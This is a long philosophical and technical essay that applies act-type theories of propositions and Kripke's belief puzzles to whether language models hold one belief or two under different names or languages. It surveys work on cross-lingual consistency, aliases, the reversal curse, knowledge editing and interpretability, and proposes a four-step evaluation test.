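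She might instead try to avoid the dispute by reporting that the model believes a sentence to be true. W. V. O. Quine considered a similar treatment of belief reports in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who speaks only Czech can believe that Superman can fly without having any opinion about an English sentence. Conversely, someone who doesn't know what "fly" means can learn from a reliable source that "Superman can fly" is true in English. A report about a sentence is therefore a poor substitute for a report about a belief. It also would not resolve the model's two answers about Paderewski, since the model accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" in one conversation and rejects it in another.

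## Individuating contents by types of cognitive act

Thinking that London is pretty is an act of predicating prettiness of London. A tourist might do this today and again next week, and so might anyone else. Each occasion is a separate event, but they are all instances of one type of act. Soames, in *Cognitive Propositions*, identifies the content of the thought with this type, and Peter Hanks defends a similar view. Types of act can be more or less specific. For example, waltzing is a type of dancing, and waltzing backwards is a more specific type. If contents are act types, they can also be more or less specific, and people like Kripke's Pierre and Peter may have thoughts with different contents that we report with the same that-clause.

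### Entertaining, judging and believing

Frege and Russell thought that propositions represent things by themselves, and that someone represents London as pretty by grasping a proposition that already does so. Soames objects that nobody understands what such an entity would be, or why grasping it would make a person represent anything. He starts instead from the fact that people represent things as being certain ways. To predicate prettiness of London is to represent London as pretty, and the act is true if someone who performs it represents London as it really is.

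Soames explains how an act can represent something, which may seem odd, by comparing it with how an act can be intelligent. An act has no IQ, but we call it intelligent because performing it is behaving intelligently. In the same way, an act represents London as pretty because performing it is representing London as pretty. Others object that we can entertain the proposition that arithmetic is incomplete but can't *do* it. Soames accepts that his theory departs from ordinary talk here, but considers this a minor drawback in a useful theory.

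For Soames, to entertain a proposition is to perform it, which a person can do without taking a view on whether it is true. Other attitudes add something:

- To judge that London is pretty is to predicate prettiness of London while affirming this and accepting it as a possible basis for action.
- To believe it is to be disposed to judge it.
- To assert it is to commit oneself, by uttering something, to treating it as something one knows.

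Hanks thinks that the basic act is judging, so predicating prettiness of London already commits a person to London's being pretty. Reiland, in *Reference, Predication, Judgment and their Relations*, quotes Hanks on the sentences "Frege was a logician", "Was Frege a logician?" and "Frege, be a logician!" All three combine Frege with the property of being a logician, but Hanks holds that stating, asking and ordering are different types of act, so the sentences express different propositions.

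Hanks has to explain sentences such as "If London is pretty, tourists will enjoy it." The speaker doesn't judge that London is pretty, although she seems to predicate prettiness of it. Hanks answers that some contexts cancel the commitment that predication otherwise carries. Soames doesn't need this answer, but he has to explain what turns entertaining a proposition into judging it. A language model might write "London is pretty" as a line for a character in a play. On Soames's view, it may have entertained the proposition without judging it. On Hanks's view, the fictional setting would have to cancel the judgement. An evaluator can't tell from the sentence alone that the model has judged anything.

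### Different acts that represent the same thing

Suppose Mary has heard that Russell tried to prove something called logicism, but doesn't know that logicism is the thesis that arithmetic is reducible to logic. She believes that Russell tried to prove logicism, but not that he tried to prove that arithmetic is reducible to logic. Both beliefs relate the same man to the same thesis in the same way, but Soames distinguishes them by what a person has to do to have each one. For the first, Mary only has to pick out the thesis by its name, but for the second she would have to entertain the thesis itself, by predicating reducibility of arithmetic and logic.

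Anyone who thinks of the thesis by entertaining it is thinking of the thesis, but someone can think of the thesis without entertaining it. In general, one act is a special way of performing another if every performance of the first is also a performance of the second, but not vice versa. If the first also represents nothing more than the second, the two acts are true in the same circumstances, but they are different types of act and so different propositions. Soames calls such propositions representationally identical but cognitively distinct.

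In an example from John Perry, a shopper follows a trail of sugar through a supermarket. In a mirror he sees a man with a torn bag and thinks, "He is making a mess." Then he realises that he is the man. He has predicated making a mess of the same person all along, but now he thinks of that person in the first-person way. Perry concluded that the shopper comes to believe an old proposition in a new way. Soames agrees, and adds that believing it in this way also involves believing a new, more specific proposition.

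Soames tells a similar story about himself. When he came to Princeton in 1980, he met a distinguished man whom people called Peter Hempel, and only later learned that he was the famous philosopher Carl Hempel. Soames could then truthfully say that he had only just realised that Peter Hempel was Carl Hempel. He already believed that the man was identical to himself, so this can't be what he had just realised. In *Linguistic Cognition, Understanding, and Millian Modes of Presentation*, Soames says that the new belief was a more specific act, in which he predicated identity of Hempel and Hempel while picking him out first as "Peter Hempel" and then as "Carl Hempel".

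Picking something out by a name is different from thinking that it has that name. When Pierre thinks of London as "Londres" and predicates prettiness of it, his thought would still be true if nobody had ever called the city "Londres", but the thought that the city is pretty and bears that name would be false.

Salmon could describe Soames's discovery without a new proposition by saying that Soames came to believe an old one when he took it in a new way. He and Soames agree about which propositions sentences containing names express by virtue of their meaning, but disagree about whether speakers also use these sentences to assert more specific propositions. Soames's account fits our habit of saying that people in his position have learned something. But both accounts describe the same change in the person's thinking, so the person's later behavior is unlikely to show which is right.

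### What "general" means in this proposal

Someone who sees a red bird and thinks of it as red predicates redness of a bird that she picks out by sight. Soames describes this as a special case of "the more general act" of predicating redness of that bird, where "general" means less specific. People perform the more general act whenever they predicate redness of the bird, however they pick it out, so someone who sees it and someone who has only heard about it can share a content. Soames calls his theory the cognitive conception of propositions, but the label "general-act proposal" also fits it in this sense of "general".

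The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls propositions general in an unrelated sense, if they are not about any particular item. The proposition that London is pretty is about one city, but the act type is unspecific because it leaves open how people pick out the city. Thinking that all rabbits are shy by using the word "lapin" is a fairly specific type of act with a general content. To keep the two senses apart, it helps to call act types coarse or fine and reserve "general" for contents about all, some or typical members of a kind.

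### Coarse and fine types in the puzzle cases

The theory separates a coarse type that covers both of the believer's ways of thinking from finer types that each cover one of them.

| Case | Shared coarse type | Finer types |
|---|---|---|
| Pierre and London | Predicating prettiness of London | Doing so while picking out the city as "Londres", or as "London" |
| Peter and Paderewski | Predicating musical talent of Paderewski | Doing so while recognising him as the man from the concerts, or as the man from politics |
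| Pierre and rabbits | Thinking that rabbits are shy | Doing so while picking out the species as "lapin", or as "rabbit" |

Soames holds that Pierre believes both the coarse proposition that London is pretty and its negation. His finer-grained beliefs don't conflict. He believes the proposition that requires him to pick out the city as "Londres", but doesn't believe its negation. He rejects the corresponding proposition that requires him to pick it out as "London", and believes its negation instead. So when Kripke asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, he is asking several questions with different answers. The problem doesn't arise for Marie, who knows the city only as "Londres". If she believes every proposition we might reasonably be asking about, the answer is yes whichever one we mean.

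It isn't obvious how fine the finer types should be. Soames discusses a report that Juan, who speaks only Spanish, has just learned that water is H₂O. Soames takes the report to concern a belief in which Juan picks out the substance by the word "water" or a translation of it. The corresponding type for London would cover both "London" and "Londres", so Pierre would again believe a proposition and its negation. To separate his beliefs, we need types tied to a particular word. Soames accepts that we can't report some of the beliefs that motivate Pierre without using or mentioning French words.

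The words in a report often don't determine which type it concerns either. Soames can truthfully report that John asked whether Martha was Soames's wife even if John didn't know her name, because the report concerns the coarse type. The report in the Hempel case concerns a finer type, because the names were essential to what the speaker had realised.

Types tied to a particular word don't help with Peter, since he uses "Paderewski" for both the pianist and the politician. Here Soames appeals to recognition. To recognise something, in his sense, is to connect immediately what one is now thinking about it with what one thought before, without having to infer that it is the same thing. He distinguishes three acts, each of which predicates a relation of a man and himself:

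- P1: thinking of the man twice and predicating the relation, whether or not one recognises him the second time.
- P2: doing the same while recognising him.
- P3: doing the same without recognising him.

Anyone who performs P2 or P3 also performs P1. When Peter begins to have doubts, he might ask, "Is Paderewski the musician the same man as Paderewski the statesman?" He understands the question and asks it sensibly, although he thinks of one man twice without recognising him. Soames concludes that recognition isn't part of what the sentence means, but that speakers may use sentences to assert propositions that require it.

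Peter's opinions about musical talent are two separate thoughts, and Paderewski occurs only once in each. Soames holds that recognition also connects separate thoughts, so when Peter talks about politics, he can recognise Paderewski from earlier political conversations but not from conversations about concerts. This explains why he doesn't combine his opinions and notice a conflict. It also makes the finer types depend on how Peter's thoughts are connected, much as Crimmins and Perry's account depends on his two notions. If a model were in Peter's position, comparing the words of its answers would not reveal the difference. An evaluator would have to check whether the model uses facts from concert reviews when it reasons about the politician.

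The same problem can arise with a single word. Suppose a child learns "rabbit" from wild animals, later hears it in a pet shop, and thinks it names two species. If she has seen both wild and pet rabbits, the finer types may differ in how she picks out the species by sight. Soames allows for such differences. In his example, a man who already knows that his friend Tom has a pet cardinal watches a bird and is surprised to learn that it is Tom's cardinal. What he learns requires him to pick out the bird by sight. If the child had learned about both animals only from books with similar descriptions, the only difference might be her failure to recognise that they are the same species.

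Different ideas about rabbits are not enough to make two cognitive acts differ in type. According to Soames, fully understanding a word like "water" requires knowing what speakers commonly presuppose about the substance, such as that it falls as rain, but this information is not part of the word's content. Two people can therefore use "rabbit" to think the same thing even if one associates the word with timid animals in fields and the other with tame ones in hutches. An evaluator who finds that a model associates different facts with "rabbit" in different conversations hasn't yet shown that the model has two beliefs rather than the one suggested by the that-clause.

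### All, some and typical rabbits

No one could think that all rabbits are shy by thinking of each rabbit in turn. In *Propositions as Cognitive Event Types*, Soames treats such thoughts as predications about properties. He starts with two functions. One, g, assigns to each object the proposition that it is a rabbit. The other, h, assigns to each object the proposition that it is shy. To think that all rabbits are shy, a person

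1. applies a further function, f(all), to g, which yields the property of being true of every object that is a rabbit;
2. predicates this property of h.

To think that every rabbit is shy, a thinker thinks of being shy and predicates of it that it holds of every rabbit. To think that some rabbits are shy, she predicates of it that it holds of at least one rabbit. "Most rabbits are shy" could work the same way, with "more than half of all rabbits" in place of "at least one rabbit". She needs to be able to think about being a rabbit and being shy, but she doesn't need to think about any individual animal.

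Hanks gives a similar account. According to Reiland, Hanks holds that to judge that everything is coloured is to predicate being universally instantiated of the property of being coloured. Reiland doubts that this analyses the thought, because understanding what it is for a property to be universally instantiated plausibly depends on already understanding what it is for everything to have it. The account may correctly describe the structure of the thought without explaining how anyone comes to have that thought.

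A generic such as "rabbits are shy" could correspond to at least two acts. A thinker might predicate of the property of being shy that typical rabbits have it, much as in the treatment of "all" and "some". Or she might predicate something of the species, as she does when she thinks that rabbits are widespread, since no single rabbit is widespread. A species can't be shy in the way an animal can, so she would have to predicate a related property, such as having members that are typically shy. These acts have different targets, so they are different types even if they are true in the same circumstances.

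Contents with "all", "most" and "typical" represent the world differently from one another, while using "lapin" instead of "rabbit" changes only how the thinker picks out the species. An evaluator could therefore be wrong about a model's general belief by recording "all" when the belief is about what is typical, or by combining beliefs about one species that the model doesn't connect.

Recognition also helps explain why Pierre doesn't conclude that the beech in front of him is protected. According to Soames, someone who recognises an object can combine what she predicates of it now with what she predicated of it before, without any further premise. If this also applies to species, Pierre could draw the conclusion directly only if he recognised the species his neighbour calls "beech" as the one he read about in French.

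### Holding an attitude to an act

Speaks argues in *Act theories and the attitudes* (2019) that it is difficult for Soames and Hanks to explain both what it is to hold an attitude to an act of this kind and which ways of thinking of an object can be part of a proposition.

In *Cognitive Acts and the Unity of the Proposition* (2019), Speaks raises the question about attitudes for judgement. On Soames's view, to judge that London is pretty is to predicate prettiness of it in a way that involves forming or activating dispositions to treat London as one treats pretty things. Speaks points out that someone might have these dispositions while only wondering whether London is pretty. Pierre's case is an example. He may already be disposed to treat the city he calls "Londres" as pretty, for instance by recommending it to friends in France. If he then asks himself in English whether London is pretty,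 he predicates prettiness of the same city. He meets both conditions, but he doesn't judge that London is pretty when he thinks of it as "London".

Soames requires that the predication involve the dispositions, not just accompany them. Speaks argues that it is hard to say what this involvement is. Causation isn't enough, because the predication could cause the dispositions even if the person is only wondering. If the person had to recognise the connection, she would need a further attitude, which would need explaining in the same way. Hanks avoids this difficulty for judgement, because he holds that to predicate is to judge, but Speaks argues that Hanks still faces it for other attitudes.

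One possible reply is to describe dispositions as finely as contents. Pierre is disposed to recommend the city when asked about "Londres", but not when asked about "London". This gives the right result for Pierre, and it would also suit evaluators, who can test how a model behaves when they use different names. But it doesn't explain how an act must relate to a disposition for the person to count as judging.

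Speaks raises a related problem about how the parts of an act fit together. Suppose a woman sees a burning person in a mirror, without realising that it is herself, while thinking about herself for some other reason. She predicates being on fire of the person in the mirror, and she thinks of herself in the first-person way, but she doesn't think, "I am on fire." Performing the whole act therefore takes more than performing all its parts, and it isn't enough for one part to cause another. Seeing the reflection might cause her to think about herself, notice the flames and think, "I am on fire," without ever thinking that the person in the mirror is on fire.

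Reiland replies that Speaks wrongly treats the theory as one about acts with parts. Someone has to bring London and prettiness to mind before she can predicate prettiness of London, but bringing them to mind is a precondition of the predication, which is itself simple. This removes the need to explain what holds the parts together, but it makes the finer types harder to defend. Using flour from a different shop doesn't make baking a loaf a different type of baking. Likewise, if picking out the city as "Londres" is only preparation, a defender of finer contents has to explain why it makes any difference to the type of predication that follows. Speaks similarly argues that identifying propositions with simple acts of predication would give up the explanation of first-person thoughts.

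### Which ways of thinking count

Predicating humanity of Plato on a Thursday, doing so in Peru and doing so while dancing are all specific types of act, but nobody would count them as different contents. Soames excludes them by holding that a special way of performing an act is a separate proposition only if it adds nothing but mental steps by which the thinker performs an essential part of the act, such as picking out its target. A thinker picks out Plato by using the name "Plato", not by dancing, so using the name can make for a separate proposition.

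The principle handles these examples well, but it is less clear how it applies to variations in the means. Someone might pick out London by writing its name in capitals or by saying it in a Glasgow accent. If every detail of how she uses the name counts, these are different contents. For a language model, "London" and "LONDON" may consist of different tokens. Soames could reply that the thinker picks out the city by using the name, and that its typeface or pronunciation plays no further part. This seems right for capitals, but it requires a way to decide when two strings are the same name. That question is part of the puzzle about Peter, who thinks that two men are called "Paderewski".

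Even with the principle, there are a great many propositions. Soames holds that a speaker who says "Peter Hempel is Carl Hempel" asserts a set of them. One places no restriction on how the thinker picks out the man. Another requires the thinker to use the name "Peter Hempel" for the man's first occurrence in the proposition, another requires "Carl Hempel" for his second, and another requires both names. The speaker usually wants to convey the last of these.

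Soames replies that he is not adding anything to the world. People perform these acts whether or not we call them propositions, and what matters is whether calling them propositions solves problems. He admits that many of them will be of little or no use. This is a good reply to the charge of inventing entities, but it means that a model that accepts "Peter Hempel is Carl Hempel" has one new belief or several, depending on how finely the evaluator divides acts. A figure such as "the model holds 300 false beliefs" is therefore meaningful only if the evaluator says how finely she divides them.

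### Whether the acts do any work

A deeper objection is that the acts are redundant. "Bill sneezed" expresses a content, but "Bill sneezed Sam" doesn't. The difference can't be that only the first corresponds to an act, since people can also utter the second, or think of Bill, sneezing and Sam in turn. The natural explanation is that the concept of sneezing combines with one individual at a time. But someone who thinks propositions are structures built from concepts can give the same explanation without mentioning acts. If we already need concepts and rules for combining them to say which act a person has performed, the act seems to add nothing.

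Soames could reply that he is trying to explain something else, namely how contents represent things. A structure of concepts doesn't represent anything just by being a structure, and his theory traces the power to represent to people who represent things. This answers part of the objection, but the concept of sneezing is already about sneezing, and the theory doesn't explain why. The objection still seems largely correct about when two beliefs are the same. Pierre's beliefs differ in how he picks out London, and a theory of fine-grained concepts could use the same difference.

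The objection is stronger for general contents. It is fairly clear what someone does when she predicates prettiness of London, but much less clear what she does when she applies f(all) to a function from objects to propositions. Soames uses such functions as stand-ins for complex properties and hopes something more cognitively realistic will replace them. Until then, his account of "all rabbits are shy" describes when the thought is true better than it describes an act anyone performs.

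Jeff King has raised a similar doubt about the order of the steps. Someone who thinks that Bill loves Mary might predicate loving Mary of Bill, or predicate loving of the two of them as a pair, and which she does seems to make no difference to what she thinks. If these are different acts, the theory distinguishes contents that seem to be the same. If they are the same act, we need to know which differences between steps make acts different.

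Philosophers who accept act types also disagree among themselves. "6 cubed is greater than 14 squared" and "216 is greater than 196" concern the same numbers, but a person who hasn't done the arithmetic can believe one without the other. Soames separates them by distinguishing direct from mediate (or indirect) predication. A thinker predicates being greater directly of the number when the sentence uses "216", but reaches the number through a combination of the cubing function and 6 when it uses "6 cubed". In the "6 cubed" case, the number is not a constituent of the proposition, although the proposition's truth depends on it.

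Hodgson, in *The Act-Type Theory of Propositions as a Theory of Cognitive Distinctness*, argues that mediate predication is not the best way to explain the difference, and proposes a version of the theory that draws the same distinctions without it. In Soames's defence, phrases of this kind don't always pick anything out. "The king of France is wise" seems to express a content although there is no king for anyone to predicate wisdom of directly, and an alternative would have to explain this too. Hodgson still accepts act types, so an evaluator can distinguish beliefs about "6 cubed" from beliefs about "216" whichever version is correct.

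### Whether a language model can perform the acts

According to Soames, all representation ultimately depends on what agents do when they perceive and think. But an act type that nobody has performed can still exist if people have performed the simpler acts that make it up, just as a sentence can exist although nobody has uttered it. Soames even allows a proposition to be true without existing, such as the proposition that a certain molecule, which nobody has ever thought about, is a molecule.

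A model believes that London is pretty only if it is disposed to judge that London is pretty, and it can judge this only by predicating prettiness of London. An evaluator can't show that the model predicates this by pointing out that its answer expresses the proposition. On Soames's theory, propositions represent things because agents can, so the evaluator needs independent evidence that the model represents London as pretty.

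The theory doesn't set a very high standard for such evidence. Predicating needn't be intentional or conscious, and Soames says that any organism that can perceive or think of things as being certain ways can do it, even if it can't think about propositions. He writes about organisms, but nothing in his explanation of predication obviously requires a living thing. The model trained on Othello moves is a plausible candidate for predication, because its internal states represent particular squares as black or white. Whether this amounts to predication depends on what the model does with those states.

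It is harder to say whether a model can pick things out by name. Soames describes two ways of acquiring a word for a kind. A person can pick up the word intending to keep its existing content, or encounter some members of the kind and use the word for whatever kind they belong to. A model trained only on text has not encountered any rabbits, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the right kind of intentions. If they are right, such a model cannot acquire the word in either way. But Soames says only that each way is sufficient, so Mandelkern and Linzen could still be right to suggest that a model can inherit a word's meaning by joining the history of its use.

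The woman in the mirror example thinks of herself and of being on fire without thinking that she herself is on fire. A model might similarly represent a city and a property without representing the city as having the property. When it processes the question "Is London pretty?", its activations may represent both London and prettiness, whatever it answers. Evidence of predication would have to show that the model combines the two, for example by treating London differently from cities that it does not represent as pretty.

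## Finding one belief or two inside a language model

A model that represents London as pretty might have one representation of the city or two. "London" and "Londres" might activate the same representation, so that what the model has learned under one name is available under the other. Or each name might activate a separate, unconnected representation, as in Pierre's case. The model's answers don't settle which is true. Someone with two separate opinions of the city might happen to find it pretty under both names, and someone with a single opinion might fail to express it in a language she speaks badly.

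### Agreement across languages

Models often answer the same factual question differently in different languages. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages. The models often failed to give a fact in one language that they gave correctly in another. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) compared the answers of two older models, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, in several languages and found that the correct answers overlapped less between dissimilar languages.

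The problem persists in newer models. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tests four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers sampled 20 free answers to each question with varied wording, converted the answers into English, and compared how often each answer occurred in different languages. The answers still varied systematically with the language, which a single unlucky sample could not explain.

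*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures agreement in one direction only:

consistency = 1 − P(other language wrong | English right)

For example, if a model judges 60 claims correctly in English and 45 of those correctly in Hindi, its consistency is 75%. This one-way measure is preferable for fact-checking because counting matching answers would reward a model for being wrong in both languages. But shared errors are useful for finding shared beliefs. A model could learn separately from English and Hindi texts that Paris is the capital of France, but if it gives the same unusual wrong answer in both languages, one shared representation is a more likely explanation.

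Training can make a model's answers more consistent without necessarily unifying what produces them. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained models on 60,000 facts in 12 languages using several methods. The gains from the method that improved consistency most did not carry over to free-form answers. The gains from rewarding models for consistency across languages carried over better, and the models' internal processing seemed to become less specialised by language.

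### Agreement across two names in one language

An evaluator can avoid the complications of translation by using two names for the same thing in one language. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took such names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They asked about 14,672 facts using both the article's title and other names, which gave 15,888 pairs of questions. In one pair, the 2023 model Pythia-12B answered that David Guetta is a DJ and that Jack Back, Guetta's pseudonym, is an actor.

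All 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, sometimes answered correctly when given one name and incorrectly when given the other. Spelling differences mattered least, while aliases and abbreviations mattered most. Models did not always do better with the article's title. Pythia-12B wrongly answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered that Pepillo II, the same man, played soccer.

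In a preliminary test on 14,489 pairs, Pythia-12B got one answer right and the other wrong in 23.7%. This figure understates how often the model failed to carry a fact over to another name. The counts imply that it was right under the article's title in 7,106 pairs, but wrong under the other name in 2,821 (40%) of those. It was wrong under both names in another 6,775 pairs, which count as consistent even if the two wrong answers were different.

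Despite these failures, some evidence suggests that models often partly connect different names for the same person, a possibility that Kripke's story leaves out. Nishida and colleagues counted how often each name occurred in the training text of several models. The total number of mentions of a person, under any name, predicted accuracy even after they adjusted for mentions of the name in the question. If the names were completely separate, texts about "David Guetta" shouldn't help with questions about "Jack Back". However, the correlations are small, only 0.15 for Pythia-12B on alternative names, and facts about famous people may be easier to guess.

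### From A to B, but not back

A model may also be able to use a connection in only one direction. Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong and colleagues called this the reversal curse after finding that models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". For example, a model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. Many researchers saw this as a basic limit of models that predict text from left to right.

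Later results suggest that the limit depends partly on the training data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on statements in one direction, and it answered almost none of the reversed questions. When they added training data they call an identity bridge, it answered 50%. According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, don't have this limit.

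A model's failure to reverse a fact is not evidence that it has two beliefs about Bob, because it may have a single representation of Bob that it can reach from Alice without being able to get from Bob to Alice. But because such failures occur, an evaluator who asks whether two names refer to the same thing should ask in both directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that swapping the terms does not always produce a valid reversal. For example, "London is a city" does not imply that every city is London.

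### Editing a fact under one name

Knowledge editing gives researchers a more direct test. They change some of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. If two names lead to the same representation, an edit made using one name should also change the answer when the question uses the other.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tried this on 120 facts about well-known subjects. After editing with a method called ROME, LLaMA2-7B gave the new answer 99% of the time under the name used in the edit and 73% under an alias. The smaller GPT2-XL did so 96% and 53% of the time. The models rarely gave the new answer when a question identified the subject through another fact instead of naming it (4% of the time for LLaMA2-7B).

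The 73% suggests that the names share a good deal, but the failures are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the editing method. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested edits to Llama-3.1-8B on related questions, which included aliases, reversals and chains of several facts. The model scored 52% before editing, 51% after editing with ROME, 84% with a method that sends relevant questions to a separate trained model, and 90% when the prompt contained the new fact and some worked examples. Every method started from the same model, so ROME's failure doesn't show that the model couldn't connect the questions.

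Edits transfer less well between languages. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that edited models seem to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. In *CLM-Bench* (2026), Hu, Zhou and Xiao used a method called MEMIT to edit 1,000 facts in Llama3-8B. After edits in Chinese, the model scored 63% on the new answers in Chinese and 20% in English. After edits in English, it scored 75% in English and 44% in Chinese.

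Even the 44% may not reflect any transfer. Hu and colleagues counted matching tokens, so a model can get part of an answer right without having learned the new fact. PMET, another editing method, scored 42–43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whichever language the edits were in. An unedited model would probably score about the same. In another demonstration, Hu and colleagues edited one fact differently in Chinese and English, and the model then gave a different answer in each language. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to producing a Pierre, although Pierre acquired his opinions by learning about London, and the researchers wrote the model's answers into its weights.

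Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, explain mathematically why edits may not spread. ROME treats part of a layer as a memory that converts a key, the pattern of activity produced by the subject's name, into a value that leads to the answer. An edit in English adds a change r₁ to the value for the English key k₁. For the key k₂ that the subject's name produces in another language, the same edit adds αr₁, where

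α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The matrix C describes how keys vary across a large body of text. If the two keys are identical, α is 1 and the whole change carries over. If α is 0, none of it does. In Llama-3.1-8B, α reached about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu in every layer.

Verma and colleagues also found that the change needed in the second language points largely in a different direction from r₁, as we might expect if the model has to produce the answer as a different word. Poor transfer could therefore mean that the model represents the subject separately in each language, or only that it produces the answer separately. A test with two names in one language distinguishes these possibilities better, because the answer is the same word for both names.

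There are other reasons to interpret these failures cautiously. Verma and colleagues point out that an editing method doesn't necessarily change the layer where the model stores a fact. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that its method can make edits in one language spread to others. Agreement between languages is also ambiguous. Verma and colleagues cite a finding by Ifergan and colleagues that a model can answer consistently in two languages without sharing a representation between them.

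### Features shared between languages

Researchers can also look for shared representations without changing anything in the model. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes a model's activations so that only a few of its many units are active at once. Some of these units, often called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. In an example Chalmers discusses, a unit found in Claude 3 Sonnet was active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When researchers amplified the unit's activity, the model kept returning to the bridge in its answers.

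*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports features for grammatical concepts that are shared across very different languages. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports many features specific to one language, mostly in the middle and later layers. The findings are compatible, since a model could share some concepts across languages and still need language-specific features to produce words in each one. Neither paper shows whether a model has one representation of London, because a model could use the same grammatical features across languages but represent facts about cities separately in each.

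Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) came closer to this question in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* by using statements that mix languages while referring to the same things. Consistency varied with language family and script, and one layer acted as a bottleneck. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, produced promising improvements. This suggests that some inconsistencies arise while the model is processing a question, even when it has the relevant information.

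A feature that is active for both "London" and "Londres" would not by itself show that the model has a single representation of the city. Chalmers mentions that the Golden Gate Bridge unit also responds to other bridges. A supposed London feature might similarly respond to any large European capital, so researchers would have to check that it is much less active for Paris and Berlin.

### Propositional interpretability

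Chalmers argues that finding a model's concepts is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know the model's attitude, since a model that represents a war may believe that the war has started or have the war as a goal. He uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to explain a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. To avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds, he allows for generalised attitudes, such as a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees.

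Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a thought logger, which would use the facts about a system's computations, and perhaps its environment, to produce a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible because someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The logger would therefore have to record only active judgements or those most relevant to some purpose. Chalmers would also like it to record the system's reasons and the mechanisms behind each attitude.

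No current method does all of this. Truth probes usually test one proposition at a time, and sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than whole propositions. Models can write out their reasoning as propositions, but this writing may misrepresent or omit the processes that produced the answer. Chalmers sees some promise in work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find people's names, another to find countries, and a third to find which names and countries the model had connected. Together the probes could produce entries such as "Greg lives in Italy".

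The question about Pierre would arise as soon as a thought logger was used to record beliefs. If researchers trained a probe to label both "London" and "Londres" as London, the log would contain contradictory beliefs about one city. If they gave the names different labels, it would contain consistent beliefs about what appear to be two cities. The log's format doesn't determine which labeling is right. Chalmers takes his format from the philosopher David Lewis, who would record the proposition that a sentence expresses in a given context, either in our language or in the subject's. Chalmers is open to new notation for propositions that neither language can express, which would help if researchers already knew which propositions to distinguish.

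Chalmers expects theories of mental content to provide this knowledge, although he acknowledges that none is complete. Many of them combine two principles. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a pattern that reliably occurs in response to cats represents cats. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. These principles seem to favour different answers about Pierre, because both of his ways of thinking carry information about the same city, but he uses them differently when he plans and reasons.

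Many philosophers also hold that content depends on a system's surroundings. On their view, a model's word "water" represents H₂O only if the model is suitably connected to H₂O. Chalmers thinks that mental states have this "wide" content, but also a "narrow" content that depends only on what is inside the system. Pierre's beliefs about London could have the same wide content but different narrow contents. Chalmers suggests recording narrow contents with descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. This works when the believer associates a different description with each name, but a believer may associate the same description with both, as in Kripke's example of Plato and Platon. An evaluator therefore needs to test how the model uses each name.

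### A four-step test

These methods can be combined into a test of whether a model represents one thing in two ways, though the combined test is not an established procedure. Nishida and colleagues used versions of the first two steps, Kripke's *modus tollens* case suggests the third, and the fourth comes from research on editing. The names David Guetta and Jack Back are a convenient pair to test, because Pythia-12B has already given different answers about them.

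1. Elicit the claim under each name. The evaluator asks for the occupation of David Guetta and, in a separate conversation, of Jack Back. She repeats both questions with different wordings, to check that each answer is stable.
2. Ask whether the names refer to the same person. She asks whether Jack Back is David Guetta, and whether David Guetta is Jack Back. She also asks about pairs of names that belong to different people, in case the model tends to answer "yes" or "no" to everything.
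3. Pose an inference that needs both premises. She tells the model that if a photograph is from 1990, Jack Back is in it, and that David Guetta is not in it. She then asks whether it follows that the photograph is not from 1990. As controls, she repeats the question with one name in both premises, and with the names of two people who are known to be different.
4. Change the representation under one name and check the other. She edits the model so that it describes David Guetta as an architect, then asks about Jack Back. She also checks reworded questions about Guetta, to see whether the edit works, and questions about other DJs, to see whether it has spread too far. She then restores the model and makes the edit under the other name.

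The control questions matter in the second step because models can be bad at recognising that two names refer to the same thing. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered correctly for 33% of the true pairs and 71% of the false ones, an average of 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. So a "no" from this model about Jack Back would give the evaluator almost no information.

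The third step shows the model both names, which may lead it to make a connection it otherwise wouldn't. A harder version would use two facts the model learned in training, one under each name, and mention neither name in the question. *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes a similar design, in which a model must combine facts expressed in different languages.

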